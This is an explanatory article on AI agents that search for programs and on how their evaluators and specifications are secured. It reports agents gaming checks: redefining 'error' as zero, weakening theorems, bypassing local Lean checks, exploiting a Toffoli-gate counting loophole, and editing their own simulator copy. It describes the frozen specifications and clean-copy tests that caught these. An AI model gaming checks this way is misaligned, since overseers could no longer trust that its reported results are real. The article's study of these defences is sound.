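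A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement, and the agents could edit the files they worked with. An agent could, for example, redefine "error" so that it is always zero, which would make any program provably accurate. It could also weaken the theorem or add a convenient axiom. Shirobokov and colleagues therefore check every submission in a separate, clean environment against a frozen copy of the specification. The theorems and all the definitions behind them must be unchanged, the proof may use only Lean's standard axioms, and the proved cost must match the claimed one.

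These precautions were necessary because some candidates had bypassed the agents' local Lean checks and others relied on inaccurate cost estimates. The external check and criticism from other teams filtered them out.

### Errors in the specification

Some exploits survived because the flaw was in the specification. In one case, agents took advantage of how it counted Toffoli gates, a type of three-qubit operation, without improving the circuit. In a hypothetical case, if a specification counted T gates but not Toffoli gates, an agent could replace T gates with Toffoli gates and correctly prove that the gate count, as specified, had fallen. Lean would accept the proof. People and agents found such loopholes, and the researchers revised the specifications.

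A proof therefore shows only that a program meets the stated specification, which may not capture what people intended. That is still a large gain, because people can study one specification before the run instead of thousands of programs afterwards. They also have to trust the definitions the specification uses, including the definition of a quantum program. Shirobokov and colleagues based their definition on a published logic, but changed parts of it to suit their purposes and to resolve ambiguities in the original paper.

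The same concern arises when AI translates ordinary mathematics into Lean. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) describes another framework for proving quantum algorithms correct. It cites work on defective Lean benchmarks and a paper arguing that a successful Lean check does not guarantee that the proof in ordinary language is correct.

A specification can also be stricter than necessary. To match earlier work, the one for the light-sensitive molecule requires the program to be correct for every input state, including some that are physically impossible. The fusion specification requires correctness only for states that electrons can actually be in. People made that choice before the search began, and it made the agents' largest improvement on the fusion problem possible. The improvement uses the fact that at most two electrons can share a point on the program's grid. It cut the number of simulation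 steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step required 1.42 times as much computation.

The resource measure is a proxy too, since some designs for quantum computers would make qubits or gates relatively harder to provide. Shirobokov and colleagues avoid this problem in the three simulations because each new program uses both fewer qubits and fewer T gates, which is an improvement under any sensible weighting of the two.

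### Evaluators that the search builds for itself

Strict evaluators are often slow. The full test of a prefetcher in the championship takes Kon and colleagues more than a day. Their system builds on DuoDiscover, a framework that Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues introduced in October 2026. Its agents develop fast approximate evaluators, which Kon and colleagues call yardsticks, alongside the candidate programs. An agent screens its ideas with a yardstick and sends the promising ones to a more thorough test that takes two to four hours. It never sees the results of the full test.

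The agents could shorten their yardsticks as they liked, by using fewer recorded workloads or simulating less of each. Kon and colleagues measured how often the yardsticks and the thorough test agreed on which of two designs was better:

| Workloads in the yardstick | Speed compared with the thorough test | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times faster | 86% (19 of 22) |
| 16–20 | 26 times faster | 77% (55 of 71) |
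| 7–15 | 65 times faster | 57% (142 of 250) |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times faster | 50% (67 of 135) |

The smallest evaluators were no more accurate than chance, and no faster than the next size up. Agents that choose their own evaluator evidently don't always choose a good one. The best evaluator's accuracy of 86% is uncertain because it was measured on only 22 pairs.

A bad yardstick can cause good designs to be discarded unnoticed. Kon and colleagues argue that bad yardsticks could not harm the run because the thorough test decided which designs survived, but that test catches only false successes. The agents screened an estimated 19,800 candidates and sent only 1,521 to the thorough test, rejecting about 92%. Running that test on a random sample of the rejects would give an estimate of how many were good.

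The best prefetcher made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the championship's baseline, compared with 3.5% for the human winner. On a version of the processor with smaller caches, its gain held up well, at 12.0% on 469 new combinations of four workloads compared with 14.0% on the 14 combinations used in the search.

This was due in large part to measures that kept the real evaluator out of the agents' reach. Agents could modify their own copy of the simulator, but the thorough test compiled each design against a clean copy, with no network access. Automatic checks rejected designs that read forbidden data, exceeded the storage limit or copied a published entry.

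*Janus* (2026) describes a related system that corrects its approximate evaluators as results from the real one arrive. Across five domains, it matched the final improvement of an ordinary search with 59.1% fewer real evaluations. Both systems reduce how often people must use a trustworthy evaluator, but they still need one to correct the approximate ones, so they don't help with goals that have no trustworthy evaluator.

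### Goals without a fast, reliable evaluator

People can sometimes create an evaluator by doing some theory first. A program can't test a claim about every possible network, but Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes how to avoid this limit for a problem about dividing networks into groups. Existing mathematics turns certain small structures, called gadgets, into theorems about how hard the problem is in general. AlphaEvolve searched for better gadgets, and each one it found immediately gave a stronger theorem.

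Most experimental science can't test a candidate by running a program. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) points out that AI agents can automate the planning and analysis of research, but the final test still requires a real experiment. Robotic laboratories help, but they are still much slower than a program. If an experiment takes a day and a laboratory can run ten at once, testing 5,000 candidates takes 500 days. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and research funders.

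Online businesses can test ideas quickly on real customers, but customers' behaviour changes from week to week. Gong (2026) warns in *PEAR* that a search which keeps whatever scores best may therefore keep changes that only coincided with a temporary rise. For instance, a new ranking rule tested during a holiday could outscore a better rule tested the week before. Gong's system tests each change in four stages, from replayed data to a full trial on live traffic, and promotes it only when the gain is statistically significant. In two live tests on an industrial search service, orders per daily user rose by 2.7% and 3.3%.

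Even a reliable measurement of orders does not show whether customers are better off. A rule that persuades people to buy things they later regret would also increase orders, and the regret may take months to appear. Education, medicine and public policy have the same difficulty, because the results people care about take years and depend on many other causes. Test scores or short-term health measures are available sooner, but a search would select for those measures alone.

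Rare failures are even harder to test for. An evaluator can confirm that a control program for a power grid handles a thousand simulated storms, but the goal is to handle accidents that nobody has anticipated. If the simulator leaves out such an accident, a program that would cause it can still receive a perfect score.
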